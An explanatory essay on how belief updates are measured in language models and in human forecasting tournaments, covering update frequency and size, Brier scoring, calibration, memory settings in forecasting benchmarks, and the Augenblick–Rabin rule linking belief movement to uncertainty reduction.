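# What a model's belief updates reveal about the reliability of its knowledge

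## What is a belief update, and how is one read from a language model?

A belief update is a change in how likely someone thinks a claim is, usually after learning something new. Psychologists and economists have studied for decades how people update their beliefs. Researchers now study the same question in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting one small piece at a time. They are interested partly because, in forecasting tournaments, people who revised their probabilities often and in small steps were more accurate than people who revised rarely and by a lot. If something similar held for models, how a model's probabilities change might show how far to trust it on a subject before anyone knows the right answers.

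Take one question: will Bashar al-Assad cease to be president of Syria by 1 May 2020? Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, use it to explain how they measured updating in a four-year tournament. Their imaginary forecaster starts at 25%, comes back and enters 25% again, goes up to 45% and ends at 9%. Say that this takes six weeks. Say also that a language model gets the same question once a week over the same period and answers 30, 34, 34, 31, 38 and 35%. (The model's numbers are invented for this example.)

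Each of these numbers is a reading, which is one probability obtained at one moment by any method. The readings for one question, in order, make up a forecast stream. Update frequency is the number of different forecasts in the stream, counting the first. The person has three (25, 45 and 9), and the model has five because one of its six answers repeats the one before. Update magnitude is the average size of the step from one forecast to the next different one, ignoring direction. The person's steps were 20 and 36 points, which average 28. The model's were 4, 3, 7 and 3 points, which average a little over 4. Confirmation means actively re-entering the same forecast. One of the person's four entries, or 25%, was a confirmation. The model's second 34% looks like a confirmation too, but it is doubtful that it counts as one.

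### Scoring the forecasts

Assad was still in office on 1 May 2020, so the event did not happen. Forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The person's final 9% scores 0.09², or about 0.008, and the model's final 35% scores about 0.12. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The tournament used a version that doubles these numbers for yes-or-no questions, so scores run from 0 to 2 and a 50% forecast gets 0.5. Two papers can therefore report very different scores for equally good forecasts. The tournament also scored every day after a person's first forecast, carrying the latest one forward until the person changed it, so someone who stayed at 45% for a month got worse scores for those days even if they later moved to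 9%.

A single question proves very little. Had Assad fallen in April, the 9% would have scored 0.83 and the 35% only 0.42, and the model would have looked like the better forecaster. With many questions, we can split the score into parts, two of which matter here. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should occur. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

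Ten questions are enough to show the difference. Suppose that five of the ten events happen.

- Ana answers 50% every time. Her calibration is perfect, her discrimination is zero, and her Brier score is 0.25.
- Ben gives 80% to five questions, of which four come true, and 20% to the other five, of which one comes true. He is just as well calibrated as Ana but he can tell likely events from unlikely ones, and he scores 0.16.
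- Cleo sorts the questions exactly as Ben does but answers 100% and 0%. Her discrimination equals Ben's, her calibration is worse, and she scores 0.20.

Models can fail in either way. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded what web search services returned every two days for 150 open prediction-market questions, then replayed the results to several models after nearly all the outcomes were known. The average forecast of four models was as well calibrated as the market price, but its discrimination (which the paper calls resolution) was about half the market's. The models were closer to Ana than the market was. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5, also had a calibration problem. Events to which it gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time.

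In this sense, a model's knowledge of a subject is reliable if its probabilities on that subject are accurate and well calibrated. Stable answers can still be unreliable. A model that answers 5% every time is perfectly stable, but it is badly wrong if such events happen 38% of the time. Ana is the most stable of the three forecasters and knows the least. Stability might still turn out to be a clue to reliability, but that needs evidence, so the definition should not assume it.

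### Four ways to read a belief

The simplest way to read a model's belief is to ask it for a probability. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how much that probability captures. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments) and asked for 16 outputs per case, some probabilities and others decisions. They then estimated one hidden quantity per case that best accounted for all the outputs. For the most capable models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of that hidden quantity, but it was a much poorer summary for weak models.

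So a stated number from a strong model is decent evidence, but its main weakness for studying updates is coarseness. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a study of how models translate between words and probabilities, points out that a model may only ever express a few distinct values. The experimenter can also cause coarseness through the choice of scale. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, asked for a score from 1 to 10. On such a scale, the invented model above would have answered something like 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4. Its update frequency would have dropped from five to two and its update magnitude would have risen from 4 points to 10, with no change in what it believed.

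The timing of the confidence question also matters, because many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the confidence a model gives before this reasoning, which concerns its chance of solving the problem at all, from the confidence it gives afterwards, which concerns one particular answer. Because the two concern different things, the difference between them is not a belief update, though an experimenter could easily mistake it for one.

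The second method uses token probabilities instead of the stated number. A token is a word or a piece of one, and at every step a model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. An experimenter can ask a yes-or-no question and record the probability of "Yes" instead of the word the model prints. This gives a fine-grained reading, but an unreliable one when the model reasons before answering. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that once the reasoning has named an answer, the probabilities at the final answer mostly reflect what the model has just written. They can be very close to 0 or 1 regardless of any earlier doubts. To avoid this, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) went back, for some tests, to the point 95% of the way through the reasoning and required a one-token answer there. Yuan and colleagues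 note that token probabilities also shift with the length of the prompt and the settings used to generate text, and in their own comparison neither token probabilities nor stated scores were clearly better. Other studies disagree about which is better. This may be because, as *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports, the result can change with the way of measuring, even when the answers are identical.

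A third approach uses another model to rate the beliefs expressed in a text. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as a judge to read each step of a model's reasoning and rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the text expressed a belief. This works even when the text contains no numbers, as in an argument about values, but the judge can only rate what the model wrote down. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other judge models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters, on about 20 problems each. These correlations show respectable agreement on which passages express more confidence, but they are weaker support for measuring updates, because an update is the difference between two ratings and carries the errors of both.

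Finally, researchers can infer a model's beliefs from what it does. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models choose batches of chemical and biological experiments and inferred from each batch which options the model favoured. They also had a judge infer this from the model's reasoning, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.76. Neither method could capture beliefs about combinations, such as a temperature that is good only with a certain ingredient.

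Actions can also fail to reveal a large update. A bet that wins two points if Assad goes and loses one if he stays is worth taking whenever the probability that he goes is above one third. A model that moves from 45% to 90% takes the bet both times, so its choices don't show that its belief changed. Actions also depend on attitudes to risk and on how the choice is worded. The weaker models that Smolin and Wilder tested often needed a higher degree of belief to act when a choice was presented as a bet than when the same choice was described in other terms, though the strongest models mostly did not.

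A model's stated probabilities can differ from the ones its actions imply. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found a marked difference between the probabilities a model stated for its own choices and those implied by its actual choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues (2026) test for this mismatch by comparing cases in which the model stated the same probability. If its actions still correlate with the truth among those cases, the model was using information that its stated probability did not reflect.

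None of this shows that models have beliefs in the sense that would interest most philosophers, and it does not need to. He and colleagues use the word "belief" loosely, for what a model's output expresses. Smolin and Wilder care whether talk of belief predicts what a model will do next, and they grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. Keeling and Street (2024) raise a more practical worry in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They argue that even if models do have degrees of belief, reported confidence, agreement among repeated answers and token probabilities might all fail to track them. Token probabilities, for example, attach to pieces of text and not to claims about the world. This worry is a good reason to compare several kinds of reading. But a reading can be useful even if it does not reveal an inner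 state, provided that it predicts something worth knowing, such as accuracy.

### What changes when the forecaster is a model

The people in the tournament updated whenever they wished, but the surrounding software usually schedules a model's updates. Tao and colleagues took a reading every two days. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays past prediction-market questions alongside dated news. It sets the number of readings at roughly the square root of the number of days available, with a minimum of three and a maximum of ten, so an 81-day stretch gets nine. Within each part of that stretch, it favours days when the market price moved or a lot of news came out. This is a sensible way to find interesting moments, but it should also make a model's updates look larger than they would on ordinary days. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) has no fixed schedule. Its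 models maintain a set of forecasts as simulated time passes and choose when to move on.

A person also remembers the last forecast, at least roughly. A model may not. Yuan and colleagues used two separate prompts, one with an early date and no news, the other with a later date and a news item, and took the difference between the answers as the update. The model never saw its first answer when it gave the second. Ye and colleagues call this kind of arrangement memory-free, and compare it with a memory-on version in which the model passes itself a notebook from one date to the next. The choice matters a great deal for how large the updates look. Tao and colleagues ran one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, through the same questions with different kinds of memory:

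| What the model saw at each date | Average change between readings | Brier score over the whole stream |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence, last forecast with its reasons, own notes | 4.5 points | 0.228 |
| New evidence, last forecast with its reasons | 4.9 points | 0.232 |
| All evidence so far, no earlier forecast | 5.9 points | 0.232 |
| New evidence only | 8.4 points | 0.237 |

Removing all memory nearly doubled the average change and made the scores only slightly worse. Part of the extra movement occurs because a model that sees only the latest search results has lost the older evidence as well as its old forecast. Restoring the evidence alone removed more than half of the difference. The notebook in *Forecast-Dojo* improved the Brier score for six of twelve models and worsened it for the other six, so memory does not reliably improve accuracy. An experimenter can therefore make the same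 model look like a cautious updater or a jumpy one by changing its memory setting, with little effect on its accuracy.

Unlike a person, who changes by learning something, a model keeps the same weights (the numbers fixed by training), and only the text in front of it changes. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes this point about examples placed in a prompt. A model's "update" is thus a comparison between its responses to two texts. A model also has more than one possible stream. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Starting the Assad question five times may likewise produce five somewhat different streams, partly because of readout noise,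 which is variation between readings when the underlying belief has not changed.

Frequency is the least informative of the three human measures when applied to a model. The invented model made five different forecasts because somebody asked it six times, and with daily questions it might have made thirty. A person's count reflects attention and effort, but the count for a model questioned on a fixed schedule mostly reflects the schedule. Confirmation is only slightly more informative. A person who re-enters 25% has reconsidered the forecast and decided to keep it. A model without memory that answers 34% twice is not confirming its first answer, because it cannot see that answer. Showing the model its last forecast makes a repeated answer more like a person's confirmation, although the model still could not choose to stay silent.

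The size of updates can still be compared between models that answered the same questions on the same dates, with the same evidence, memory and answer scale. Comparing models with people is harder. People enter a new number only when they think a change is worth the trouble, which presumably excludes many small updates, while a model queried on a schedule also answers in weeks when nothing happens. The average tournament forecaster moved 20 points per update and Gemini moved 4.5 points between readings, but this doesn't show that Gemini was more careful.

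## What did forecasting tournaments find about small, frequent updates?

People are easier to compare, because everyone in a tournament draws on the same pool of questions, faces the same scoring rule and can update at any time. The main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events. It won a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 and was sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, used two years of the project's data, covering 743 people and 199 events, and found that people who updated more often tended to be more accurate.

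That left open whether the size of the updates matters. Older research gave reasons to expect either answer. In laboratory experiments, people often moved in the right direction but not far enough, which suggests that forecasters who make larger updates should do better. But people also overreact to recent or vivid news, which suggests the opposite. Atanasov and colleagues tested this with data from all four years of the tournament. They also wanted to know whether skilled forecasters update in a recognisable way, because an employer could then spot them early. A newly hired analyst has no track record, building one takes months, and some questions (about the effects of climate change, for instance) will not resolve for a very long time.

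### Separating habit from luck

The study covered people who worked alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts, and who had changed their forecast on at least ten questions. That left 515 forecasters and 481 questions, half of which stayed open for 81 days or longer. The average person answered 113 questions and changed the forecast on 43 of them. Most people updated infrequently, and the average was two forecasts per question, a first forecast and one update. The most common changes were 10 points and 5 points.

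Forecasters chose their own questions, so someone could look skilled just by picking easy ones. To correct for this, the researchers measured how many standard deviations each Brier score was from the average for the same question.

A second problem arises if updating and accuracy are measured on the same questions. Suppose someone starts the Assad question at 70% and later drops to 5%. Assad stayed in office, so this one question produces both a bad score and a large update. Cases like this would create part of any correlation between the two. To avoid this, the researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured updating on one half, and used it to predict accuracy on the other. They did this for 50 random splits, in both directions, and reported results from the middle of the range.

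The split removes the effect of one-off accidents but not of habits. A person whose first forecasts are regularly wrong will need large corrections in both halves. This explains most of the findings about update size.

The table shows the main results for each of the three measures. A positive number in every row except the first means that people with more of that habit scored worse.

| | Update frequency | Update magnitude | Confirmation |
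|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a person's two halves | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Correlation with Brier score on the other half | −0.32 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Regression coefficient, all three measures together | −0.079 | 0.098 | 0.028 |
| The same, adding intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness | −0.060 | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| The same, adding past accuracy instead | −0.037 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
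| Predicting first forecasts only | 0.007 | 0.121 | 0.030 |
| Predicting last forecasts only | −0.181 | 0.044 | 0.045 |

All three habits were very stable, more so than accuracy, which correlated at 0.75 between halves. But a stable habit is not necessarily informative, since confirmation was also stable and, on its own, had almost no relation to accuracy.

Update magnitude had the strongest relation to accuracy, at 0.45, which means it can account for about 20% (0.45 squared) of the differences in accuracy. That is a lot for a measure that requires no knowledge of the outcomes, but some careful people may still make big updates, and some careless people small ones.

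Each regression coefficient gives the change in the standardised Brier score when one habit rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. On the tournament's raw 0-to-2 scale, the regression predicts a score of 0.36 for an untrained person with average habits. If the same person typically moved by 10 points instead of 20, the predicted score would be 0.33, and with moves of 31 points it would be 0.39. Frequency makes about the same difference. The predicted score would be 0.33 for a person making 2.8 forecasts per question and 0.39 for one making 1.1. Confirmation matters much less. Going from almost never confirming to confirming 37% of the time raises the predicted score from 0.35 to 0.37.

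Confirming a forecast, or resubmitting it unchanged, had no correlation with accuracy on its own but was associated with slightly worse accuracy in the regression. People who updated often also confirmed often (the two correlate at 0.51), so the benefit of frequent updating masked the harm from confirming. Confirmation was unrelated to update magnitude. In a simple statistical forecasting model, we would expect the two to be related, since a more cautious model would make smaller changes and more of them would round to zero. The human forecasters seem to have decided separately whether to change a forecast and how far to move it, which a language model might not do.

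### The four kinds of updater

To show how the habits combine, Atanasov and colleagues split the forecasters at the median frequency (1.6 forecasts per question) and the median magnitude (19 points). They then scored each group on the half of the questions they had not used for sorting.

| Updates | Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
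| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

Lower is better for the Brier score and the calibration error, and higher is better for discrimination. The best and worst groups' Brier scores differ by 0.14, and discrimination accounts for about 0.12 of that. People who made small, frequent updates were better calibrated, but their advantage came mostly from being better at telling which events would happen. The comparison doesn't adjust for differences in intelligence, training or effort between the groups, so it shows how useful the pattern is for identifying accurate forecasters but not what causes their accuracy.

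Smaller updates also went with better accuracy among superforecasters. The project gave this title to the top 2% of performers each season and invited them to work in teams from then on. The researchers analysed 175 of them separately. On average, they made 5.1 forecasts per question and moved by 11 points, about half the distance of the main sample. The coefficient for update size (0.100) was nearly the same as before. The coefficient for frequency shrank to −0.053 and could have been due to chance in a sample of that size. Perhaps a fifth or sixth forecast on a question adds less than a second one does.

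### Good starts and later improvement

Small updates and frequent updates are associated with accuracy for different reasons, as the last two rows of the first table show. People who made small updates had much better first forecasts, but their advantage had shrunk by the last forecast. When the researchers divided each question's lifetime into thirds, update magnitude was unrelated to accuracy in the final third (a coefficient of −0.001).

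Forecasters who updated often were no more accurate than others at first, but they were far more accurate by the end, and their advantage grew in each third of the time a question was open.

The Assad question shows why a good start leads to small updates. Someone who starts at 10% can move at most 10 points toward the right answer of 0%, while someone who starts at 60% can move 60. Atanasov and colleagues interpret the pattern as a kind of self-knowledge, in which forecasters could tell roughly how good their earlier numbers were, and those who had started well saw that they had little to correct. That may be right, but a simpler process would produce much the same pattern. Less news contradicts a good first forecast, so even a forecaster with no insight into their own accuracy would have less reason to change it.

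The people who updated often also differed somewhat from those who made small updates. Frequent updaters logged in more, answered more questions and clicked on more news links. They knew more about politics and scored higher for open-mindedness, but not for fluid intelligence, which the project measured with tests of reasoning and numeracy. Small updaters had higher fluid intelligence but did not appear to work harder.

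Update size is therefore more useful than update frequency for judging a model's knowledge, because it indicates how good the initial forecasts were. This holds only if the forecaster responds to evidence, since someone who ignores the news will also make small updates, however good their first forecast was. The human study partly guarded against this by excluding people who hardly ever updated and by not counting a repeated forecast as an update of zero.

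### Would smaller updates have made anyone more accurate?

The study includes a good test of the advice to update in smaller steps, and the advice fails. The researchers kept each person's first forecast and made every later update up to 30% smaller or larger. The forecaster from the Assad example went from 25% to 45% and then to 9%. With updates 30% smaller, the forecasts become 25%, 39% and about 14%. With updates 30% larger, they become 25%, 51% and about 4%. Since Assad stayed in power, the smaller updates leave this person's final forecast further from the truth.

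Shrinking updates across the whole sample also made the Brier score of forecasters' last forecasts up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20 to 30% made it 0.3% better. Even the people who already made small updates would have gained slightly (0.7%) from larger ones. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones. The remaining 10% would not have improved with any change the researchers tried.

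Choosing the right forecasters made far more difference than adjusting their forecasts. In the same analysis, small updaters' forecasts had an average score of 0.22, about a quarter lower than the large updaters' average of 0.29.

The simulation favours larger updates because it scored only each person's last forecast, by which time most streams had probably moved towards the right answer. A different test, based on how far a rational forecaster's beliefs should move in total, suggests that the same people moved too much on average. But neither result supports mechanically shrinking a forecaster's updates, because that leaves the first forecast unchanged.

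In the training experiment, the project randomly assigned about half of its forecasters to a course that took roughly an hour. It taught them to look up base rates (how often similar events have happened before), average conflicting sources, and revise their forecasts when news arrived. The course didn't tell them to make smaller updates, but their updates averaged 19 points, compared with 22 for untrained forecasters. They also made somewhat more forecasts per question, 2.2 against 1.9, though that difference could be due to chance.

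Training also improved accuracy, and the researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the improvement came from changes in updating. They attributed 29% of it to smaller updates (95% confidence interval 9 to 55%), 17% to more frequent updates (−2 to 35%), and almost none to confirmation. They concluded that training made people update in smaller steps, "which in turn boosted accuracy".

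Because training was randomly assigned, there is good evidence that it reduced the size of updates. The evidence that smaller updates improved accuracy is much weaker, because nobody randomised update size. Learning to use base rates could easily have produced both effects. A forecaster who has learned to ask how often long-serving rulers fall in a given year might start the Assad question at 10% instead of 40%, which improves the score and leaves less to correct later. Atanasov and colleagues mention this explanation and give an example from statistical forecasting. In 2016 FiveThirtyEight published two versions of its US election model, and the one that included economic indicators as well as polls made smaller updates than the one that used polls alone.

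The benefit of training may also depend on the scoring method. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, rescored data from the same tournament, covering 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. They argue that errors made near the end of a question should count for more, because incoming information makes forecasting easier and late mistakes less excusable. They report that training and teamwork may not improve foresight at all when scores are weighted this way. This weighting would presumably also favour frequent updaters over small updaters, since the advantage of small updates had vanished by the final third of a question.

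### What update size adds to other clues

Once someone's past accuracy is known, update size adds little information. When Atanasov and colleagues included each person's accuracy on the first half of the questions, the coefficient for magnitude fell from 0.098 to 0.024, while past accuracy had a coefficient of 0.173. (The article's text gives the smaller figure as −0.024, but the table shows it as positive, and 97% of the random splits also gave positive values.) This is only a weak objection to using update size before any outcomes are known, which was the point of the exercise. For that purpose, the fair comparison is with other clues available equally early.

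In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) compared update magnitude with other predictors of accuracy, using the same 515 forecasters and 481 questions. Update magnitude was a better predictor than most. Its correlation with accuracy on the other half of the questions was again 0.45. The strength of the correlation was 0.27 for fluid intelligence and 0.10 for political knowledge. People's ratings of their own expertise had no correlation with accuracy, and having an advanced degree had almost none.

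Forecasters' distance from the crowd, which can be measured early, predicted accuracy better than the size or frequency of their updates. The researchers combined everyone's forecasts into a single crowd forecast and measured how close each person was to it. This distance correlated with accuracy at 0.60, or at 0.52 using only each person's first forecast on a question. They then ran a type of regression that gives a predictor no weight unless it improves the predictions enough to justify the extra complexity. They ran it twice, swapping the two halves of the questions. Distance from the crowd on first forecasts received weights of 0.137 and 0.098, while update magnitude received 0.004 in one run and 0.040 in the other. Update frequency received about −0.03 in both.

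This fits the earlier finding about good starts. If small updates mainly show that someone's first forecasts were good, then a more direct measure of those forecasts, such as their distance from the crowd forecast, should make update size partly redundant. The two measures do overlap a lot, with a correlation of 0.66. When a crowd forecast is available, distance from it is therefore a better early clue than update size, though it penalises the rare forecaster who disagrees with everyone and is right.

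Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, also tested frequency, using two seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, IARPA's successor to the original contest. In the first season, volunteers forecast 188 questions. As the questions resolved, the researchers repeatedly checked what best predicted a forecaster's accuracy on the remaining questions. Among measures of past performance, the total number of forecasts a person had made was the best predictor until about 40 questions had resolved. After that, past accuracy was the best predictor. The analysis separately counted how many different questions each person had answered, so the result partly reflects people returning to the same question.

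The results were different in the second season, when the 547 forecasters were paid workers who had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session. Past accuracy was the best predictor as soon as there was any, and the number of forecasts mattered much less. Himmelstein and colleagues think this is probably because the workers differed less in how active they were. The volunteers had returned to questions because they wanted to, while the paid workers had a quota to fill. A language model that forecasts on a fixed schedule is in much the same position as the workers. The study did not test update size.

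The newest work on finding good forecasters relies more on short tests. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, developed cognitive tests that predict forecasting skill without waiting for outcomes. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* takes an hour and explains 75% of the differences in forecasters' accuracy. That figure comes from a different sample than the 20% for update size, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an employer with an hour would learn more from the test than from watching how candidates update.

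### Slow questions and changes of direction

Small updates may be linked to accuracy partly because of the kind of questions the tournament asked. In 92% of the questions that the researchers could classify, timing mattered to the outcome, as in "Will this happen by 1 May?" Usually the event did not happen, and questions that had a deadline and ended with no change made up 73% of the total. Small, frequent updates suit such questions because each quiet week makes the event a little less likely, so a good forecaster can start with a low probability and lower it a few points at a time.

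The researchers checked whether people's general updating habits predicted accuracy on the remaining questions, where something changed or timing was irrelevant. The coefficient for update magnitude was 0.028 (standard error 0.022), which is not distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.087 on the deadline questions that ended without change. The estimate was less precise because only 165 people had answered enough of the remaining questions, but it was also about two thirds smaller. The coefficient for update frequency changed less, from −0.053 to −0.045.

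Atanasov and colleagues state in their main text that magnitude was significant in every check, and they argue that their results would hold even if more questions had ended in change. Their appendix does not support the first claim and only weakly supports the second. The relation might well exist on questions of this kind, but this study does not establish it.

The study's measures of update frequency and size also don't show whether a forecaster keeps reversing. Suppose one person answers 20, 30, 20, 30 and 20%, and another answers 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%. Only the first reverses direction, but both make five forecasts with an average step of 10 points, so they score the same on these measures. Update magnitude is also the same, at 60 points, for somebody who jumps from 20 to 80% on decisive news and stays there and for somebody who jumps to 80% and then all the way back. The second person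 makes one more forecast, but that only counts as more frequent updating, which was a good sign in this study.

Atanasov and colleagues measured how often forecasters updated and how far they moved, but not how often they changed direction. They write that accurate forecasters "are not flip-floppers", which may be true, but their study didn't test it. Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov's popular account of the research, goes further and describes jumps such as one from 40 to 80% as "sudden reversals". That jump is a large update, but whether it is a reversal depends on the direction of the forecaster's previous update.

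### When large steps are right

Atanasov and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to sport or drug trials, because information in those fields comes in big pieces. A single injury can change a football team's season. Drug trial results usually become public in a few highly informative steps, and someone who changes their forecast by only 5 points when a drug fails its main test has not understood the news.

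The researchers also considered political upheaval, which can abruptly end a long period of stability. They thought it unlikely that their findings depended on calm conditions, since the tournament covered the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. This is somewhat reassuring, but the weak result on questions that ended in change is a reason for caution, and the researchers agree that the study should be repeated in a more volatile setting.

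People who update frequently risk reacting to irrelevant information, as often happens in laboratory tasks where they must learn which of several cues matter. The tournament forecasters mostly avoided this because they updated only about once per question, so their second forecast was likely to reflect new information. We can't assume that each update does so when a forecaster makes thirty forecasts on a question.

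Fildes and colleagues (2009) studied experts who adjusted statistical models' forecasts in supply chains, and found that large adjustments improved the forecasts while small ones made them worse. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that the experts may have made some of the small changes mainly to show that they were paying attention. They also point out that the tournament forecasters were revising their own forecasts and could remember the reasoning behind them, whereas the supply-chain experts were adjusting forecasts produced by a model. A language model that receives an old forecast without the reasons for it is closer to the supply-chain experts in this respect.

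## How far should a rational forecaster's beliefs move?

Comparing forecasters shows who moved their beliefs more, but not whether anyone moved them the right amount. Judging that from the news is hard, because someone would have to decide what every story meant for every question, and experts often disagree. Probability theory avoids this problem because it fixes how much a rational forecaster's beliefs should move in total, on average, whatever the news turns out to be.

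Here, a rational forecaster starts with a correct first forecast, or prior, and revises it by Bayes' rule. With a correct prior, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Bayes' rule combines the old belief with how well each possibility explains the new evidence.

### Why the average update is zero

Suppose a forecaster gives a president an 80% chance of re-election and knows that a poll will come out tomorrow. Polls of this kind point to the eventual winner 60% of the time. The poll will favour the president with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%, in which case Bayes' rule gives a new forecast of 0.48/0.56, or about 86%. With probability 44% the poll will favour the challenger, and the forecast should fall to 0.32/0.44, or about 73%. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 80%.

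This is no accident. The chance of seeing some piece of evidence, times the probability of the event given that evidence, is the chance that both occur. Adding this up over all the evidence that might appear gives the overall probability of the event, which is where the forecaster started:

average next belief = Σ P(evidence) × P(event | evidence) = P(event) = present belief

A rational forecaster's probability today should equal the probability they expect, on average, to hold tomorrow, which is called the martingale property. A forecaster who expects their probability to average 85% tomorrow already has a reason to say 85% today.

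A rational forecaster's expected update is zero, but one direction can still be more likely than the other. In the poll example, a rise has a 56% chance and a fall 44%, but the rise would be about 6 points and the fall about 7, so the two cancel out. The common claim that nobody can predict the direction of a rational forecaster's next update is therefore true only of the average change.

### Movement and uncertainty reduction

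Checking that a forecaster's changes average zero is a weak test on its own, because wild swings in both directions can also average zero. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, used the martingale property to derive how far a rational forecaster's beliefs should move on average. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast stream. They measure uncertainty as p(1−p), where p is the forecast, so uncertainty is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Uncertainty reduction is the fall in this quantity from the start of the stream to its end. They prove that a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected uncertainty reduction, over any period and for any kind of news.

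In their simplest example, someone watches two fair coins land, one after the other, and forecasts whether both will be heads. The forecast starts at 25%.

| Coins | Forecast of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

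The four results are equally likely, and their movements average 3/16. This equals the drop in uncertainty, from ¼ × ¾ = 3/16 at the start to zero at the end. No single row has a movement of 3/16, so the rule holds only on average.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecast moves from p to p′, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

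The forecaster knows p before the news arrives, so 2p − 1 is a fixed number, and the martingale property makes the average of p − p′ zero. The product therefore averages zero at every step, and so does its sum over any number of steps. Excess movement is the left-hand side summed over the stream. Augenblick and Rabin also report a normalised version, movement divided by uncertainty reduction, which should equal 1.

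The forecaster in the Assad example went from 25% to 45% to 9%, and the probability went to zero when the question resolved. The squared changes add up to 0.178, and the expected total for a rational forecaster starting at 25% is 0.188. The two revisions averaged 28 points, well above the tournament's average of 20, but the total movement was still close to the expected amount.

### Some small steps are just arithmetic

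For a forecast that starts at 50%, the expected movement on the way to certainty is always 0.25. If all the news comes at once, the forecast makes a single step of 0.50, and 0.50² is 0.25. The same total allows 25 steps of 0.10, since each has a square of 0.01. With steps of one percentage point, it allows 2,500 steps. The forum discussion *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* works out this last figure for someone who is unsure whether AI will cause a catastrophe. One participant had noticed their own probability moving by 5 percentage points every one to three weeks. A start at 50% allows about a hundred such moves, or ten a year if the question takes a decade to settle, so the participant concluded that they were probably updating too much.

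Another participant objected that evidence doesn't have to arrive evenly. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 50% chance, equally likely to strike in any week of the next ten years, and expects no warning. Each week that it doesn't happen, the forecast should fall by about a tenth of a percentage point. There is a 50% chance that the forecast will at some point jump to 100%. The expected movement is the same 0.25, but almost all of it comes from the jump.

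So somebody who checks the news every day will usually make smaller updates than an equally good forecaster who checks once a month. The difference can be large for a language model that forecasts on a schedule. If news arrives at a steady rate and the model responds to it perfectly, switching from weekly to daily forecasts spreads the same movement over seven times as many steps and divides the typical step by the square root of seven. A 4-point weekly step becomes about 1.5 points a day, even though the model's forecasts are no better informed. Among the tournament forecasters this effect must have been fairly weak, since update frequency and magnitude had a correlation of only −0.26.

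Forecasters who start with better estimates should also expect to move less. Someone who can justifiably start at 10% has an expected movement of 0.09, about a third of the figure for someone who starts at 50%. If the outcome is the only news, the average step is 18 points from 10% and 50 points from 50%. This fits the tournament finding that people who made small updates had better first forecasts. But the 10% has to be correct, because starting at 10% on events that happen half the time produces more movement than starting at 50%.

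### What a wrong starting forecast does

The same formula gives the size of the error. If the next belief averages q instead of p, the expected excess movement for that step is (2p − 1)(p − q). When the next step is the outcome itself, q is how often such events happen.

If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% probability and only seven happen, the forecast moves from 0.9 to 1 for those seven, a squared change of 0.01 each. For the other three, it falls from 0.9 to 0, a squared change of 0.81 each. The average movement is 0.25, while the expected movement for calibrated 90% forecasts is only 0.09. The excess is 0.16, which matches the formula's result, 0.8 × 0.2. The forecaster was right to accept each outcome, so all of the excess came from the overconfident initial forecasts.

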